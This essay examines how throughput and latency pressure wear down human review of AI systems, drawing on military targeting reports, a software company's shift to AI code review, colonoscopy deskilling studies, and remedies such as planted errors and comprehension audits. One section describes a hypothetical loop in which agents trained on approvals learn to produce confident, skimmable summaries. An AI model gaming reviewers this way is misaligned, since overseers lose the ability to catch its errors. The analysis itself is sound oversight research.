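Newsweek reported that the Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but different people can check different targets at the same time. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 checks take about 167 hours of work, which requires about seven people on duty at all times that day.

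These figures are only illustrative. Analysts can prepare fixed targets months before a war, so the rate of strikes on the first day doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Ten minutes might also be too short to notice that a naval building has become a school. But the strike rate alone doesn't justify skipping the check, because an army can add staff or start earlier. More staff would not help with a missile launcher that will drive away in four minutes.

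Automation can also relieve throughput pressure. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House committee that before Maven, analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Software that finds the few minutes worth watching could give those analysts more time for each target, if their commanders use the time saved for better checks rather than more strikes.

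### Less time for each review

The best-known account of very short reviews is disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the article, officers often checked little more than whether the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

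The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and its own rules. Some officers could still have spent 20 seconds on each name despite that requirement, so the reply doesn't quite rule out the account. Outsiders can't settle the matter without records of the reviews.

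If the account is right, the reviews were short because reviewers were under pressure to get through many cases quickly. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 people would have taken about 6,200 hours, or ten days with 26 people on duty around the clock. Reviewers rarely have to decide within seconds whether someone belongs to an armed group, even if a later decision to strike has to be that fast.

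Abraham's article is in the record of a congressional hearing held in September 2026, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses came from universities, research institutes and campaign groups such as Amnesty International. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Their testimony is expert opinion rather than a measurement of how long reviews take.

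### From consent to veto

When reviewers fall behind, a company may be tempted to let actions go ahead unless a reviewer objects by a deadline. Suppose the database agent proposes 12 deletions an hour and the engineer can check 10. If each deletion needs the engineer's consent, the backlog grows by two requests an hour, and managers start to complain about the delay. So the company lets each deletion go ahead after an hour unless the engineer objects.

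After about five hours, the wait reaches one hour, and from then on roughly one deletion in six goes through before the engineer has looked at it. The queue stops growing only because those deletions no longer wait for the engineer. By setting a deadline that the work didn't need, the company has turned throughput pressure into latency pressure.

AI developers describe a similar change in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic at a step where people manage by exception, so work goes ahead unless something prompts a person to intervene. At the next step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once and Claude starts most of them. This is one developer's account of one company, and it doesn't show whether more errors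 get through.

A government can also loosen the rule itself. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo prioritized faster adoption of AI and apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. That requirement never guaranteed that a person would approve each strike, but without it, an officer who is asked for a faster process has weaker grounds to refuse.

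### More automatic approval

A company can also keep human review for some work and let software approve the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that did this. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year using AI. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

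The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The typical change also got larger, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about half. Review also changed a great deal during this time.

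| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | Baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 later. Of these, the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People were also doing more careful review than before, as the number with a reviewer's written comments rose from about 39 to 65, but the AI's output grew faster.

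Similar things seem to be happening elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What reverts measure

In their study of the company, He and colleagues found no sign that its code got worse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

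Reviewers also seem to have checked the AI's work before approving it. AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval.

This is good evidence that less human review doesn't quickly lead to a lot of bad code. People may have been catching few errors serious enough to undo, or the AI reviewers may have caught as many. Either would be a reason to use people's time differently.

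However, a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. The revert rate therefore misses faults that nobody has found, faults that developers fix with more code, and code that works but is hard to maintain.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays steady or falls. If reverts fall from 2% of 1,000 changes to 1.6% of 3,100, their number still rises from 20 to about 50, and customers are affected by the number rather than the share. In the study, reverts per developer rose by about 40%, while pull requests per developer rose by 80%.

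He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out slower damage. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of year-old changes, half of them merged without human review, and count the faults in each half. It would need to compare changes of similar difficulty, since people may have skipped review on the easy ones.

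### The ironies of automation

Reviewers can also get worse at their job because the machine does so much of it. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* explained why in 1983, using the example of industrial plant operators.

Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also expect a human operator to take over when the machine fails. But skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be no better than a beginner. Taking over also takes more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

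Bainbridge warned that this could get worse with each generation of operators. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, but their successors would lack that experience. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Speed makes the problem worse if a company responds to each backlog by giving its agent more of the work. An engineer who used to investigate ten databases a day might now investigate one a month, and would have to spot the agent's subtlest mistakes with less recent experience.

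### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The most direct evidence of such a loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors did without this help after they had got used to it.

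Four Polish clinics introduced AI at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors did them all, and each had already done more than 2,000.

Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, the rate was 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

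Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other causes are possible. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, notes that the season, the mix of patients or a longer trend could have affected the result. The review found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

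A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After, without AI |
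|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill by the end. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly either, but there were only six of them, and the results don't rule out a fall of about five points. The study would also have missed a loss that affected only the smallest growths, where the Polish result suggests a loss might be.

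Some evidence even suggests that AI can help doctors learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own, though the study had only six doctors.

Together, the studies make skill loss a real possibility but don't establish it. Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off when the AI is on, because trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that it raises detection by about 8 points. The loss would matter when the AI was unavailable or when a doctor had to notice something it had missed.

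For software, the better evidence is about people who never gain the skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers used a programming library new to them. Those with AI help understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average. A company that hires developers who learn this way may find in a few years that few of the people approving its agent's code can tell when it is wrong.

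### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that good oversight takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task, and that people keep these abilities by using them. Someone who spends the day approving an agent's work has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or solve a problem from the beginning, and so gradually becomes less able to oversee the agent.

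They also describe how the agent could make this worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions, including approval. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will produce more such summaries, making it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

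One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising actions in the middle of an agent's long plan is harder than judging search results. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

Their slogan is too broad, though, because most of the evidence they cite is about people who use AI to do a task, not people who check its work. An engineer who investigates the older logs before each deletion is practising the skills that oversight needs. Speed pressure pushes people to click "yes" all day instead, without practising those skills.

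### Fewer or less experienced reviewers

The last way to lose a reserved function is to run short of people who can perform it. This can happen even without staff cuts. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew by half, but the amount each had to review still doubled.

Organizations also cut the staff who do safety work. Uber reduced its test crews from two people to one, and the Pentagon shrank the teams that kept lists of schools and hospitals. Safety staff are easy to cut because their successes are hard to see. If an engineer reviews 1,000 deletions and stops two, a manager may conclude that the other 998 reviews were wasted. If the engineer stops none, the case for cutting the job looks even stronger, although the engineer may not have had time to review the deletions properly.

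Experienced reviewers are the people a company most wants for other work. Bodkin and colleagues cite research that found AI-generated code leaves more maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced developers. When one of them leaves, a colleague can take over the approvals the same day but may need months to learn what the code does. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest a grace period of about two months, after which nobody should add to the departed expert's work unless they can explain it.

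### The argument from competition

Some people accept that speed weakens human control and think that it can't be helped. They argue:

1. In a contest, the side that decides faster has the advantage.
2. A process that waits for a human is slower than one that doesn't.
3. Some rival will remove the human.
4. So whoever keeps a human in the decision will lose.

The US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the general case for speed when he told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). He named "targeting cycles" as one area where AI provides an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is worried about autonomous weapons, concedes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that AI can process information at speeds no human team can match. The third premise is also plausible, since the record of the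 September hearing includes an August 2026 New York Times report about a drone guided entirely by AI that killed three Ukrainians.

The argument is strong for latency pressure, since a ship that waits for an officer to approve each shot at an incoming missile may sink. It is much weaker when decisions are numerous but not individually urgent. If it takes five hours to find and confirm a target and another hour for an aircraft to reach it, a ten-minute check adds less than 3% to the total time, and adds nothing if someone does it while the aircraft is on its way.

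The same is true in business. At the company with 802 developers, having a person spend 20 minutes on every pull request would take about 15 hours a month per developer, or roughly a tenth of their working time. The company would lose some of the output it had gained from AI, but not most of it.

Another reply is that deciding faster helps only if the decisions are good. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that developers train modern AI rather than program it, so nobody can reliably predict how it will behave in conditions unlike its training. War constantly produces such conditions, partly because the enemy tries to create them. Summers accepts that Western armies can't keep their current form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it and use AI to improve its quality.

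Rivals could also agree to keep humans involved. If both sides remove them, neither gains an advantage and both run a greater risk of a mistake that starts or widens a war. But each side is tempted to cheat, and cheating would be hard to detect because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls for companies and states to stop supplying AI for the kill chain altogether. That would avoid the problem of detecting cheating, but it would need the agreement of the governments most afraid of falling behind.

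### Keeping the check effective

Most remedies for erosion address throughput pressure. Mitchell and colleagues list many of them, but researchers have tested few on people who supervise AI agents, so the evidence comes mainly from similar work.

**Planted errors** show whether reviewers are still catching mistakes. They may also help reviewers catch more of them, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. An engineer reviewing an agent's deletions has a similar problem if two in 1,000 are wrong, and planting a few more wrong deletions would make errors less rare.

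A company needs many planted errors to measure detection well. If the engineer catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could be between about 56% and 94%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a run of misses as a signal that someone needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that managers could use the same data to judge employees' performance, which would give people a reason to game the test.

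**Minimum review times** stop people from approving in two seconds, but a person can wait for a timer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including a delay before the suggestion appeared. Together, the three designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that asks its staff which system they prefer may choose a less effective one.

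A minimum review time also creates a backlog unless the company limits how many proposals the agent makes. If each review must take at least six minutes, one engineer can do at most ten an hour, so the agent should propose no more than that.

**Staffing floors** apply the same arithmetic to the whole team. If an agent proposes 30 deletions an hour and each review takes six minutes, the team needs three people reviewing nonstop, or four if they take breaks. When someone goes home ill, the agent should slow down. There seems to be no direct test of such a rule for AI agents, but software can enforce it by counting who is on duty, so a busy manager can't quietly ignore it.

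Rotating people between tasks helps with tiredness and boredom, and the experiments Bainbridge cites suggest moving them off a quiet monitoring task after about half an hour. Rotation is less suitable for work that takes time to understand. An engineer who took over a half-finished data migration every 30 minutes would spend most of each turn finding out what had already happened.

Practice without AI can help restore lost skill, but the type of practice matters. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls mostly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising that an instrument had failed.

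After the clinics in the Polish colonoscopy study introduced AI, doctors still did about 47% of the study's colonoscopies without it. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, working without it nearly half the time was not enough to prevent this.

The database company could have its engineer investigate ten databases a month from the raw logs and decide what to do about each before seeing the agent's answer. This would exercise the judgment the engineer needs for reviewing, and any disagreements with the agent would be worth looking into.

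Bodkin and colleagues propose a broader test, the *comprehension audit*, for companies that build advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of recent work and meets for up to about 90 minutes with the people responsible, who must explain without AI help how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

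The audits wouldn't need to cover everything. If the staff understand only three quarters of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one thing they don't understand. If they understand 95% of it, a 99% chance requires 90 audits, so auditors would also need to look for warning signs. Nobody has yet shown that the audits reduce errors, and people can understand a system and still miss a fault in it. Bodkin and colleagues hope the prospect of an audit will itself make people more careful. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine's output more and showed less automation bias.

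All these measures take time, and a company under pressure will be tempted to drop them first. It can make them harder to drop by tying the agent's speed to how well the human review works. For example, the database agent could run at full speed while the engineer catches at least 80% of planted errors over a quarter, and at half speed when the rate falls below that. A manager who wanted more deletions would then have to improve the review or openly change the rule.
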